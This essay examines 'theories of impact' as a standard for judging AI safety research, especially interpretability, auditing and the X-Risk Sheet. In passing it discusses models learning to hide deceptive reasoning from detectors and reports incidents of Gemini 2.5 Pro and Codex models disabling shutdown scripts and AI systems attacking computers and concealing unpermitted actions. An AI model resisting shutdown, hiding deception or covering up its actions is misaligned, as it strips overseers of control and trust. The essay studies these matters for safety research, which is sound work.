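# Theories of impact as a standard for judging AI safety research

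## What a theory of impact is, and why safety research is asked for one

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Much of it concerns catastrophic risk, the chance of very large and possibly irreversible harm, up to human extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI. But safety researchers train models, run experiments and write papers much as other computer scientists do, and an outsider can find it hard to see how a particular paper would prevent a catastrophe. Funders and fellow researchers increasingly ask safety researchers to explain the connection.

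Take an invented case. Three researchers want two years of funding to build a lie detector for language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Their tool would read a model's internal activity and raise a flag whenever the model's text contradicts what its internals encode. Asked how this would make anyone safer, they write down six steps:

1. The tool catches lies that the team has planted in today's small models.
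2. It still works on the far larger models of several years from now.
3. A company that trains such a model runs the tool before releasing it.
4. The tool catches a dangerous model that the company's ordinary tests would have passed.
5. The company believes the result and holds the model back.
6. The company finds the fault and repairs it before a competitor releases something just as dangerous.

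If all six steps hold, the research prevents the release of a dangerous model. If step two fails, the team has a good result, but only about small models. If step five fails, the tool works but doesn't make anyone safer.

The team has written a theory of impact, which is a statement of how a piece of research would reduce catastrophic risk. The sequence of steps from the research result to the reduced risk is the causal route. Each step is a link, which can hold or fail separately from the others. In this case, the team controls only the first link.

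A numbered list simplifies the route by making it look like a single chain. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, point out that accidents in complex systems rarely have one root cause, and that feedback loops, safety culture and competitive pressure all contribute. They warn that asking every researcher for a direct link to a specific failure excludes work on these diffuse causes. A theory of impact can include such causes. For example, the lie detector might matter mostly because it is cheap, so that companies that would have skipped an expensive check run this one. This is still a claim about cause and effect, and people can ask whether it is true.

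### Where the idea comes from

The idea comes from programme evaluation, the branch of social science that studies whether social programmes work. Evaluators had mostly measured a programme's outcomes, but in 1995 the American sociologist Carol Weiss proposed in *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* that they should study the "theories of change" underlying it, an older name for theories of impact. The article "became a classic", according to Sharon Rallis, a student of Weiss's who later led the American Evaluation Association.

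Weiss's example was a programme that teaches disadvantaged young people work habits and a trade so that they can get jobs. Weiss broke this into fifteen "micro-steps". Young people have to hear of the programme, sign up and keep attending; the trainers have to be good; jobs with adequate pay have to exist nearby; employers have to hire the trainees, who then have to stay. Any of these steps can fail, and Weiss thought this explained why the benefits of such programmes are usually so small. In the best cases, employment was perhaps 5 to 10 percent higher among participants than among other people. By following the steps, an evaluator can learn where a disappointing programme failed, which they could not learn by measuring employment alone.

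Three years later, Connell and Kubisch (1998), in *Applying a Theory of Change Approach*, turned this into a working method for neighbourhood anti-poverty schemes. They said a good theory should be plausible, doable and testable. It is plausible if evidence and common sense suggest that the activities will lead to the outcome, and doable if the money, people and political support will be there. It is testable if it is specific and complete enough for an evaluator to track its progress. All three tests apply fairly easily to the lie detector. Its theory is plausible if there is some reason to think a method that works on small models will work on large ones, doable if a company will let outsiders' software read its model's internals, and testable if a stranger could tell after two years whether the project was on course.

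Connell and Kubisch also noticed that everyone could agree on the distant goal, such as better graduation rates, and name the first activities, but had trouble working out the steps in between. Safety research has the same trouble. It is easy to write down "advanced AI goes well" as the goal and "we train a detector" as the first activity, but hard to explain how the detector would lead to the goal.

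The method's record in its own field is mixed. In *Theory-Based Evaluation in Practice*, Birckmayer and Weiss (2000) reviewed six published evaluations of this type and found that the evaluators did not always make clear how their data related to the theory, though at least one study had identified unnecessary parts of a programme. The approach had become commonplace by the time of *Theory-Based Evaluation* (2007), in which Rogers complained that evaluators often used it simplistically.

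The theory of impact seems to have reached AI safety through charities. Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, supplied much of the field's early money and many of its people. The movement's charity founders had already adopted the method from evaluators. In *Nailing the basics* (2023), Aidan Alexander of Charity Entrepreneurship, which trains people to start charities, told funders to expect a theory from every applicant. He admitted that his own organisation had not had one on its website until that day. Research groups were also slow to publish theirs. *Do research organisations make theory of change diagrams* (2020) found only two that had published a diagram. Its author, who had recently left a research group, had helped draw one of them.

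Two months after that post, the political scientist Allan Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact*, applied the idea to research on how societies should manage AI. In his account, research produces assets, which then help somebody, such as a chief executive, a general or a head of state, make an important decision well. The assets include written answers to questions, but also trained experts and the trust that leads decision-makers to consult them. Dafoe guessed that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research came from assets other than the written product. Whatever the exact share, a theory of impact may need to be judged on these other assets, because research can influence a decision even if the paper itself does not.

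Technical researchers then began to write theories of impact too. Neel Nanda's *A longlist of theories of impact for interpretability* (2022) lists nineteen for that branch of safety research. In the same year, Hendrycks and Mazeika published the X-Risk Sheet, a form on which researchers explain how their safety paper bears on existential risk.

### Why safety research attracts the demand

A malaria charity can count deaths. A job-training programme can compare its trainees with similar people who never enrolled. Evaluators in San Diego did this and found that about 6 percent more of the participants had work after two years, though the gap had narrowed by the fifth. Nobody can make such measurements for a catastrophe that has not happened. If it never happens, that could be because researchers prevented it or because it was never going to happen. The field also can't learn by waiting for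 failures, since a permanent one "cannot be tolerated even once", as Hendrycks and Mazeika put it.

*Do research organisations make theory of change diagrams*, whose author had worked on improving the long-term future, calls it "practically impossible" to measure directly whether a group has improved it. The paper says that measuring outcomes along the way is easier, though still not easy. Somebody has to specify those outcomes before anyone can measure them.

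Alexander makes the related point that a business built on a bad idea gets feedback, because it runs out of revenue and closes, while an ineffective charity can survive for years. Researchers do get feedback, in the form of publications and citations, but this may be worse than none because it rewards something other than the goal. *Nailing the basics* gives the example of an organisation whose unspoken plan is to review the literature, find insights that seem useful and publish them. Such an organisation could publish many widely cited papers without changing anything.

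Describing work as "safety" research also brings grants, recruits and a good reputation. In *Safetywashing*, Adam Scholl (2022) argued that as the field grew, more people would have reason to present their projects as more helpful than they were, much as oil companies advertise their nature reserves. Safety-washing is presenting work as a contribution to safety when it does little or nothing to reduce risk. People can do this without being dishonest if they have convinced themselves that their work helps.

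AI makes this unusually easy, because safety and general ability are hard to separate. A more capable system makes fewer mistakes, so almost any improvement sounds like a safety improvement, yet the same system could do more damage in the wrong hands. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a separate work with the same title, measured how closely the two are related. On one widely used test of how well chatbots match human preferences, which developers treat as a measure of alignment, models' scores had a 78.7% correlation with their general capability. A company could therefore train a bigger model, get a higher score and report it as progress on safety. Asking for the causal route is one way to catch this, because the company would have to say which danger the higher score removes.

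A theory of impact is only a partial remedy for safety-washing. Dafoe observed that researchers already have "grant incentives to tell a compelling, concrete, narrative" about their work, and a funder who demands such a narrative is likely to get one whether or not it is accurate. A theory of impact helps only to the extent that someone other than its author can check it.

### Interpretability, and the direction of planning

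Most of the published examples come from interpretability, the research that tries to explain why an AI model behaves as it does. Modern models need explaining because engineers let an automatic process adjust billions of numbers until the outputs are good, instead of writing the rules themselves. The resulting model works, but they do not know how it works. Mechanistic interpretability looks for the explanation in the model's internal workings. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) says the aim is to specify a network's computation completely, possibly in a form as explicit as pseudocode, a program written out for human readers.

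Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) describes a game that serves as a practical example. Olah then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. In the game, one researcher tampers with an image-labeling network so that, for example, it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher gets only the altered network and must work out what was changed, using interpretability tools and without looking at the network's mistakes. Olah hoped that tools that could win reliably would also catch real faults later. Winning would support the first link of a route like the lie detector's, but not the other five.

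Interpretability raises the question of impact because it has so many possible uses. *Impact stories for model internals* (2023), an exercise written for a workshop of AI researchers, lists eleven. Before the session, a few safety researchers commented on the plan, and each favoured a different use: scientific understanding, editing a model's behaviour, and auditing a model for hidden faults. The intended use affects how good the work has to be. A rough method is good enough to find a dangerous ability in a model, but a researcher must be extremely thorough to show that the model has no such ability. The same experiments could therefore be nearly enough for one aim and barely a start on the other.

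How researchers choose a project is separate from how they justify it afterwards. Backchaining is choosing research by reasoning backwards from a desired outcome to what someone must do now. The lie-detector team would have backchained if they had started from "no company releases a deceptive model", asked what that would take, and arrived at a detector. Forward-chaining is choosing research by following what current findings and feedback make possible next. The team might have started with a tool for reading mood from a model's internals, noticed that it also reacted to false statements, and investigated that. Exploratory research starts from curiosity about a phenomenon, with no use fixed in advance. In that case, the team would have wanted to know how a model represents truth. Any of these approaches could lead to the same first experiment, and the team could justify it with the same six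 links.

Connell and Kubisch wanted planners to start from the long-term outcome and work backwards. Alexander gives a good reason: people who start from an activity look for evidence that it works, while people who start from the goal have to ask which activity the evidence favours. Running a vaccination camp is fairly well understood, but curiosity-led research can involve experiments whose results nobody can predict, and researchers disagree about how far the advice applies to such work.

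### Documents that look similar

A research agenda, such as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), lists questions worth answering. Even an excellent agenda can leave open whether any of the answers would lower the risk. Dafoe has written both an agenda and a theory of impact. His *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* lists questions that could prove pivotal, and his 2020 essay explains how research on such questions would have an effect.

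A broader impact statement describes the good and bad effects a piece of research might have on society. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, asked for one in every paper submitted in 2020. Researchers working on face recognition might use it to mention police surveillance. They do not have to claim that their work makes anything safer, and most would have no reason to.

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is safe to deploy in a given setting. British regulators have required them from operators of offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. An AI developer might argue that a model is safe to sell because it could not complete any stage of a simulated cyberattack. A safety case is about a system rather than research, but research can supply some of its evidence. If a company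 cited the lie detector's results in a safety case, that would confirm the third link of the team's route.

Anyone who has to write a theory of impact, or decide whether to believe one, faces two questions. The first is how another person can test the proposed path from research to impact when its last step is years away. The second is how much effort the demand for such theories diverts into stories for funders, and how much good research nobody starts because its use was not visible beforehand.

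## The published lists of theories of impact

Neel Nanda was an interpretability researcher at Anthropic when he published *A longlist of theories of impact for interpretability* in 2022. He kept hearing different explanations of how the research would reduce existential risk, so he collected nineteen of them, and later added a twentieth from Tao Lin. He wrote the post in between one and three hours, and warned that the ideas were early and scattered, that some overlapped, and that he could have shortened the list. Several later lists still start from his, as does Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's critique, *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* (2023).

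Some entries depend on a tool that reliably finds faults in a model, while others depend on a regulator or a rival company behaving differently. The table below sorts them by what each needs, though Nanda did not group them. The ranks come from a small discussion group that Nanda ran, whose members scored each of the original nineteen entries out of ten.

| What the entry needs | Entries, with the group's rank |
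|---|---|
| A working audit | Auditing for deception (2nd); auditing a finished model (3rd); training AIs to interpret other AIs (9th); auditing a training run (10th) |
| A better training method | Informed oversight (5th); intervening on training (6th); improving human feedback (8th); interpretability tools in the loss function (13th); eliciting latent knowledge (added later, no rank) |
| Better science | Force-multiplier on alignment research (1st); evidence about threat models (4th); better prediction of future systems (7th); forecasting discontinuities (11th); microscope AI (17th) |
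| Persuaded people | Norm setting (12th); a research culture that understands its models (14th); a research culture that notices how little it understands (16th); regulation (18th); cooperation between developers (19th) |
| Nothing specified | "Epistemic learned helplessness" (15th) |

Auditing is the easiest theory to follow. A company inspects a model after training and releases it only if confident that it is safe. Chris Olah called this a mulligan, a golfer's free second shot. The lie detector described earlier is one such audit. Auditing for deception is less demanding, because a team might recognise the mechanisms behind deception by looking at random parts of a model, without understanding the whole. Nanda meant this kind of audit for a future in which interpretability turns out harder than he hoped.

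Putting a tool in the loss function means using it during training. The loss is a number that measures how badly a model is doing, and training adjusts the model to lower it. Developers could add a penalty for any deceptive reasoning that the tool detects. But the model can also lower the penalty by hiding its deception from the tool. Nanda describes an ambitious version, in which the model can't fool the tool, and a modest one, in which fooling it is possible but hard enough that training tends to produce an honest model instead.

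With microscope AI, researchers train a system to do something complicated, work out how it does it, and then do the task themselves instead of deploying the system. This would require an explanation good enough to work from, which is much more than they would need to detect a problem.

The cultural entries do not depend on such a tool. Nanda borrows a bridge analogy from Olah. People who have only seen bridges made by piling up wood may not know what to worry about in a bigger bridge, but once they have watched an engineer analyse a structure, they will notice when nobody has done the analysis. Similarly, good interpretability work on some models could make people notice when it is missing for others.

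### Routes and mere benefits

Some of these entries describe short causal routes. In the auditing entry, a company learns that its model is dangerous and keeps it off the market. Other entries stop at an intermediate benefit. For example, "Better prediction of future systems" ends with a forecast, and it's not clear who would use the forecast or what they would do differently.

The theory the group ranked first has the same gap. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and interpretability would be a "force-multiplier" that speeds it up, because researchers could see why a model gives a bad answer instead of guessing. But how much that improves safety depends on the research being accelerated, which needs its own theory of impact. The group may have ranked this entry first partly because people who disagree about how AI might go wrong can all agree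 that faster safety research is good.

Nanda told readers not to take the scores seriously, calling them "very off-the-cuff hot takes". All five entries that depend mainly on persuading people finished in the bottom eight, though a group of regulators might well have ranked the entries differently.

One entry in Nanda's list, "Epistemic learned helplessness", deliberately gives no route to impact. The phrase describes people who no longer trust themselves to judge clever arguments and so decline to act on them. Nanda asks "do we even need a theory of impact?", since he considers it obviously helpful to understand an opaque system. The group ranked this entry above regulation, cooperation and microscope AI.

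Two comments on *A longlist of theories of impact for interpretability* suggest why it is useful to write down how research is meant to help. The moderator who featured the post had long had a vague sense that interpretability should help, but "had a surprisingly hard time" spelling out how. Another reader thought that understanding models better would be bad on balance, because machine-learning researchers would run better experiments and build more capable systems sooner. That reader may be wrong, but a researcher who never writes down how the work helps has no occasion to weigh the help against the harm.

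In a later review of his post, Nanda wrote that he goes back and forth on whether to think about theories of impact day to day or just do good science. Either way, he prefers having several theories in mind to reasoning backwards from a single fragile one.

### The dispute over auditing a finished model

Among the highly rated entries, the group disagreed most about auditing a finished model. Nanda favoured it because training corrects a model's outputs but gives it no feedback on how it represents its thoughts. A model might therefore learn to behave impeccably while its deceptive reasoning stayed easy to read. He compared the model's position to having sophisticated aliens read his mind, since he would have no idea how to think a deceptive thought that their instruments would miss. If developers use the auditing tool during training, the model does get feedback on its thoughts, and Nanda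 expected that pressure to stop the tool from working.

Other members of the group held the opposite view. They thought a model might learn to avoid deceptive thoughts at the moment of inspection, much as a person can act on habit without thinking. They also thought a tool used in training could stop deception before it became sophisticated, because a clumsy deceiver can't fool the tool. Training would then never produce a skilled deceiver, if one can only develop out of a clumsy one.

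Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, raised a different objection in the comments. He argued that if the audit finds nothing wrong, the model would have been fine without the audit. If it finds that the model is deadly, the company holds the model back and somebody else releases a deadly one instead. This objection holds even if the tool is perfect. In the lie-detector example, it applies to the sixth step, the race to repair the fault before a competitor releases a model.

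Shah accepted that an audit could gain time by convincing other people of the danger. For that to matter, people have to be undecided beforehand, the evidence has to convince most of them, and the extra time has to change the outcome. For a tool used in training to matter, only two things have to be true: the model would otherwise have become deceptive, and the tool prevents that. Shah added that the number of conditions isn't all that matters, because some are more likely than others, and that a developer could use one tool in training and another for a final audit.

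The replies mostly concerned what happens after a failed audit. One commenter pointed out that unless developers understand what went wrong, their next model will probably fail too, so audits work best as quality control for a team that already knows roughly what it is doing. Another thought that a company with a long lead would have time to fix the problem, and that if one laboratory reported that a training method kept producing unsafe models, the others would take it seriously. A more sceptical reader compared people inspecting a very capable AI to five-year-olds rather than to the sophisticated aliens of Nanda's analogy, and noted that an adult has a fairly good idea how to deceive a five-year-old. The same reader expected companies to ignore any warning short of a workable plan to kill many people.

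In March 2023, a year after his comment, Shah added that he had undersold auditing. He reasoned that if other developers know a company audits its models deeply, they worry less that it will release something risky and have less reason to race it. This argument is close to the cooperation entry, which the discussion group had put last.

### What the later lists added

*How interpretability can be impactful* (2022) revisited each of Nanda's ideas and considered how it would work, how valuable it would be, and what would have to happen outside the tools. The last of these does much to explain how a benefit would lead to impact. Better prediction, for example, helps only if someone is willing to act on the forecast.

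Beth Barnes, who works on evaluating AI systems, had by then posted a second list for interpretability. By the end of 2022, advocates of a broader "science of deep learning" were drawing on both lists. They wanted to study how models learn as well as what they have learned, so that developers could predict a dangerous ability before training the model that has it. They compared this to nuclear physics, where a physicist can know roughly what a bomb will do without exploding it. They separated the direct reasons for the research from incidental ones, such as the ease of publishing the work and of interesting academics in safety, which they treated as secondary. They also gave reasons to doubt the whole programme: the danger might have little to do with how networks learn, enough academics might already be studying the subject, and progress had been slow for years.

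*Impact stories for model internals* (2023) compares routes to impact by how much a human has to understand and whether the application needs a model's internals at all, as well as by how thorough the work must be. Finding out whether a model makes plans probably requires human understanding, but finding an input that makes it misbehave may not, since another AI could search for one blindly. Changing a model's behaviour often doesn't require access to its internals, because rewording the instructions or training it a little more can be enough. If an easier method does the same job, the interpretability route may be sound but still a poor reason to fund interpretability.

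The exercise also included uses that Nanda's longlist lacked. One is mechanistic anomaly detection, which means checking whether a model produced an answer for its normal reason. A model that usually gives honest answers might once give an answer because people would probably like it. A detector could flag that the answer was produced in an unusual way, even if nobody could explain what was different. This use was among those that most excited workshop participants when they discussed the list, which surprised the organiser.

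Another entry is about communicating risk, which research could help or hinder. Researchers might show that they understand a three-year-old model well but understand little about the one a company is about to release, which would usefully alarm people. Or their progress might reassure people who ought to be worried.

Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) covers an organisation's own work rather than a research method. Apollo tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and deception. It divided audits into five kinds, covering the AI system itself, the design of its training, its deployment, its security, and the institutions that govern it. Each kind targets a particular decision, which makes it easier to see who would act on the result. A deployment audit, for example, informs decisions about whether the public, outside researchers or only the company's staff should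 get access, and whether the system should be able to use the internet.

Apollo also addressed the question of what a failed audit achieves. Without good tests, a developer may learn that its alignment method failed only when a deployed system causes a disaster. With good tests, it can catch the failure early, change the method and try again, and so learn which methods work. Apollo calls this turning a "single-shot" problem into a "many-shot" one. This assumes that the developer has time for several attempts, and Shah worried that it might not.

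Apollo has an obvious interest in concluding that auditing is valuable, but it acknowledges that audits can create false confidence, that developers can learn to pass them without becoming safer, and that companies can use them for safety-washing. It also says that auditors' recommendations need regulatory authority behind them, so its theory of impact depends partly on regulation, which Nanda's group ranked eighteenth out of nineteen.

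### Narrower lists from the AI companies

Nanda, who now runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has changed his expectations for the field. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2025, summed up the change as a move from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". That December, Nanda and seven colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. In a companion post, the team listed its current theories of impact, from which it derives intermediate goals it calls North Stars.

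The team thinks interpretability is good at producing qualitative insights, including unexpected ones, but weak on completeness and precision. The team therefore dropped routes to impact that depend on near-complete understanding, such as proving beyond reasonable doubt that a model is aligned.

The route it calls the "science of misalignment" is an example of what replaced them. Suppose a model introduces a security hole into the code that monitors it. The model might have been scheming or confused. If it was scheming, the company should raise the alarm and will need strong evidence to justify drastic action. If it was confused, an ordinary fix may be enough. Researchers can collect evidence for and against each explanation of that one incident, which is far easier than showing that a model has no bad intentions at all. The team acknowledges that this choice leaves unsolved the problem of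 a model that seems aligned but could be deceiving everyone. Nanda's auditing entries were meant to help with that problem.

Other routes on the list are similarly modest. Probes are simple detectors that read a model's internal activity. They add little computation because they reuse what the model already does, so a company can run them all the time as a first line of defence. Researchers could also suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently.

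Even the 2022 argument about training reappears here in a milder form. The team calls the use of model internals in training an exciting area, but says that enough training pressure breaks any such method. It is most hopeful about nudging a model towards one solution over another, which may take only light pressure. It also insists on comparing these methods with simply getting better training data, an alternative that is absent from Nanda's original entries.

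Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a similar move. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main aim had been to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the past year it has shifted substantially towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, though it continues some basic science. Part of the reason is that developers may be losing an easier way to check their models. They can often catch problems by reading a model's written reasoning, but newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey gives the example of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

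There are also now real incidents to investigate. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and Anthropic's team has helped to work out why. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's main example of such an investigation was an exercise on what it called an easier problem, a model that resisted being shut down. The first steps of this route are therefore no longer hypothetical. But the two teams' agreement about what to work on doesn't show whether the findings lead companies to make better decisions.

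In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues propose a related standard, judging all interpretability research by how far its insights enable concrete decisions and interventions outside the field. They think the field lacks this kind of evaluation more than it lacks new methods. By their standard, "better prediction" would count for little until someone named a decision that it improves.

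### A theory of impact for every agenda

Arb Research compiled the broadest list so far while the companies were cutting theirs down. Its 2025 *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety* covers roughly 70 research agendas and gives most of them a "theory of change". The reviewers say they are specialists in almost none of these areas and spent about two hours on each entry, though they asked 50 technical researchers to quickly check the parts those researchers knew. The entries are still mostly outsiders' accounts of why someone might do the work, and the people doing it might give other reasons.

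Some entries are good. The one on unlearning, for instance, describes a model that has learned dangerous information, such as how to work with viruses. Developers make the model less dangerous by erasing that knowledge after training, which is cheaper than training the model again. A reader can see that researchers should test whether the knowledge is really gone. The entry for miscellaneous interpretability recommends alternative conceptual frameworks and methods inspired by physics, but doesn't indicate how any of them would reduce risk.

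A less visible problem is that two web pages of the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety give the same theory of change for different techniques, word for word apart from a pair of quotation marks. *Inference-time* (2025) covers steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs, without retraining it. *Inoculation prompting* (2025) covers a technique used during training, in which developers prompt the model to misbehave mildly so that it doesn't learn to connect mild misbehaviour with bad behaviour in general.

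The text mentions neither technique. It consists of assumptions, including that today's language models don't seem very dangerous, that progress will be smooth, and that dangerous abilities are harder to achieve than alignment. In the full review, the same text appears as the "general theory of change" for iterative alignment, the family that includes both techniques. The most likely explanation is that the website copied the family's text onto each technique's page.

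That makes it an editing choice rather than evidence against either technique. But a reader who opens one of the pages to learn how steering reduces risk will instead find conditions under which a whole family of methods might be enough. Those conditions are worth knowing, because if one is false, it undermines many projects at once. They don't help a funder choose between steering and inoculation prompting, or a researcher decide what result to look for. Iterative alignment is also a large category. The reviewers estimate that it has more than 500 full-time researchers, compared with 30 to 60 for *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), whose entry does name its tools and the problems they are for.

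Unlike the interpretability lists, the review included a guess, for many agendas, at how hard the alignment problem would have to be for the work to matter, on a scale from an optimistic case to a worst case. The reviewers marked both steering and inoculation prompting as aimed at the average case. A funder who expects the worst case therefore has a reason to fund other work, even if both techniques work as intended.

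### How much a long list proves

A list is an easy way for researchers to find uses for their work that they had not considered. One reader who scored Nanda's entries found that he cared most about cooperation and trust between developers, the use that the discussion group had ranked last. A team that has thought of its lie detector only as an audit tool might realise that the detector could also reassure a competitor. That would change the work, since the competitor would need a way to check the result for itself.

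A longer list of theories of impact makes it more likely that at least one will work only if they don't all succeed or fail together. *Three ways interpretability could be impactful*, written in response to Segerie's critique, opens with its author "somewhat confident" in the overall case but not in any individual point. That can be reasonable. If five routes each have a 10% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that at least one works is about 41%. But if all five rely on the same tool, and succeed or fail with it, the chance is still 10%.

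The entries on these lists are far from independent. All the audits and most of the training methods in Nanda's longlist need interpretability tools that still work on models much larger and more capable than the ones researchers practise on. If the tools stop working at that scale, about half of the twenty entries fail together.

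## How to write a causal route that others can check

Outsiders can check a causal route only if its writer predicts events that might not happen. The writer can do this by answering six questions in order: which failure the work should prevent, who would act on the result, what steps connect the result to that action, what the team can observe soon, what finding would end the project, and what harm the work could do. The order matters because each answer narrows the next. For instance, a team can't decide what evidence would be convincing until it knows whom it has to convince.

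### Six things to settle

The failure should be a specific event, such as "a company releases a model that hid a dangerous ability from its testers", so that a reader can ask whether the research would have prevented it. Writers tend to name a topic such as "deception" instead, because almost any experiment on language models has something to do with it and nobody can prove them wrong. Hendrycks and Mazeika offer some twenty failures to choose from, such as power-seeking AI and AIs that collude, but a writer who picks one still has to describe an event. For research on a diffuse cause, the writer can instead name the factor and the change they expect in it, for example that a safety check which now takes a specialist two weeks would take an afternoon.

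The next link in the route is the person who would act differently because of the result. Writers usually name "policymakers" or "the community", but nobody can put a question to either group. A better answer gives a job and a decision that comes with it, such as the manager who approves a model's release. The choice is often between someone close to the work and someone with more power. An engineer who runs a company's safety tests could adopt a new tool next month but can't stop a release, while a regulator might be able to stop the release but may never hear of the tool. It usually makes sense to start with the engineer and put the regulator in a later link, because the research team can ask the engineer what result would change their mind.

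Each link should describe somebody doing something or a measurable thing happening. "The detector improves oversight" does neither. A common mistake is to write four careful links about the experiments and only one, "companies adopt the tool", for everything afterwards. That last link combines at least two claims: that engineers can afford to run the tool on their largest model, and that their managers want them to. A writer should split a link whenever its two halves would be tested by different evidence.

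Most links lie years ahead, so the writer has to find one that the team can test now, preferably one that is in real doubt. The test should use a measure that would improve only if the link holds. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind ran a test of this kind when it investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted being shut down. The model was solving maths problems and knew that it would be switched off before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after an instruction to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. If so, telling it plainly that shutdown came first should end the resistance, and it did, every time. The prediction was worth making because it could fail, and the group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still resisted occasionally despite the same instruction.

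The writer should also say in advance what finding would end the project. Otherwise, a team can treat every bad result as a reason to refine the method. It helps to distinguish a failed method from a failed route. If the lie detector described earlier misses lies in larger models, the team can build another detector. But if larger models don't encode falsehood in any form the team can read, no detector of this kind will work and the team should stop.

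Possible harms come last, once the route is specific enough for the writer to see them. Writers often leave this part blank or mention a harm too remote to weaken their case. The lie detector has some that are harder to admit. A company that trusted it might drop slower but better tests, and a developer who trained a model against it might produce a better liar. The research could also make models more capable in general. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that researchers check for this by measuring their method's effect on ordinary performance as well as on safety, so that readers can see whether safety improved by more than it would have anyway.

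### The X-Risk Sheet

Hendrycks and Mazeika's X-Risk Sheet has fifteen questions. Seven need a written answer. The other eight have boxes to tick for yes, and a tick generally counts against the work. The form includes a warning that no single answer settles whether a paper is relevant to existential risk.

| Question, in brief | Why Hendrycks and Mazeika ask it |
|---|---|
| 1. How would the work reduce existential risk? | To get the overall case, ideally with objections and what would change the writer's mind |
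| 2. Which hazards or failures does it affect directly? | To identify the danger |
| 3. Which contributing factors does it affect indirectly? | To credit work on causes such as safety culture or the cost of safety features |
| 4. In what future scenario could it prevent sudden, large-scale loss of life, or otherwise be highly beneficial? | To separate work that could prevent a catastrophe from work that is merely useful |
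| 5. Do the findings rest on strong assumptions, outdated models or delicate settings? (box) | Fragile results are less likely to influence how people build AI |
| 6. Is it implausible that any practical system could do the task much better than humans? (box) | A future human-level AI might make the work obsolete |
| 7. Does the approach depend on hand-built features, expert supervision or reliable humans? (box) | Hand-built methods tend to lose out, and people make mistakes |
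| 8. Does it cost general ability or economic usefulness? (box) | Companies may not adopt it unless regulations force them to |
| 9. How does it improve safety more than general capabilities? | To get the case that safety gains on balance |
| 10. How might it hasten general capabilities or existential risks? | To make researchers argue against themselves |
| 11. Does it advance tasks that capabilities researchers already work on? (box) | A sign that it speeds up AI in general |
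| 12. Does it help with general goals such as prediction, efficiency, reasoning or planning? (box) | The same |
| 13. In people, does general cognitive ability or education strongly predict the skill? (box) | A sign that the skill is mostly general intelligence |
| 14. Does safety improve along with, or because of, other capabilities? (box) | The safety gain may bring a large capability gain with it |
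| 15. What else is uncertain or needs clarifying? | To tie up loose ends |

Questions 9 to 14 are the form's most distinctive part. Question 13 is about people because, if clever people are usually good at some skill, a cleverer model will probably acquire it without help from safety researchers.

Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in five sample sheets, some of them for their own earlier papers, and the answers vary in quality. For a paper that used text adventure games to test whether AI agents behave morally, they admit under question 10 that the researchers sped up their experiments by modifying a widely used software library, which also helps people who work on capabilities. They add that other tools already gave similar speedups. A reader can check both statements. For a theoretical paper arguing that optimal agents tend to seek power, they answered question 10 only with "N/A". Their answers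 to question 2 are often strings of labels from their own list.

The form leaves out half of the procedure above. It has no question about who would use the result, what the team will observe soon or what would end the project. The notes mention what would change researchers' minds, but only as something to consider. The sample sheet for a method of finding trojans (hidden behaviours that an attacker has planted in a model) comes closest to stating what would end the project. It includes the caveat that the work could be irrelevant if these trojans are very different from the hidden behaviours of advanced AI. A team could turn that caveat into a stopping rule by saying which difference would matter.

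In the year the form came out, the organisers of a NeurIPS workshop encouraged such analyses with prize money. Their announcement, *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*, offered $100,000 in prizes, half of it for explaining well how a paper related to existential risk. Several papers have since included a completed sheet, and four of them show how much the answers can differ.

The most informative of the four is in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). When a model's answers are too hard for people to verify, the researchers look for contradictions between them. In one test, they asked GPT-3.5 whether to grant defendants bail, and in a few cases it reversed a refusal after they made the defendant's criminal record worse. They answer "Not applicable" to the question about direct effects, because all the benefit would come from detecting unsafe systems and they offer no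 advice on building safe ones. They warn that a model can be perfectly consistent and still dangerous, so passing the checks "should never be interpreted as a safety guarantee". Readers can therefore see which link the work supports and which inference to avoid. The sheet doesn't name anyone who would run the checks.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) is a set of multiple-choice questions that test whether a model has knowledge useful for biological or cyber attacks. Researchers can use it to test methods for removing such knowledge. In the sheet, its developers acknowledge that the benchmark could itself guide misuse, and describe how they screened out sensitive material. But when asked for a future scenario, they only repeat that the work reduces the risk from AI-assisted weapons.

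Better answers appear a few pages earlier, in the paper's discussion of its broader impacts. There the researchers propose that biosecurity experts could examine a model more closely if it scores above some threshold. They also say that the route fails if a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers set by training), because anyone can then easily put the removed knowledge back. A funder would want to know both, but the form has no question specifically about either.

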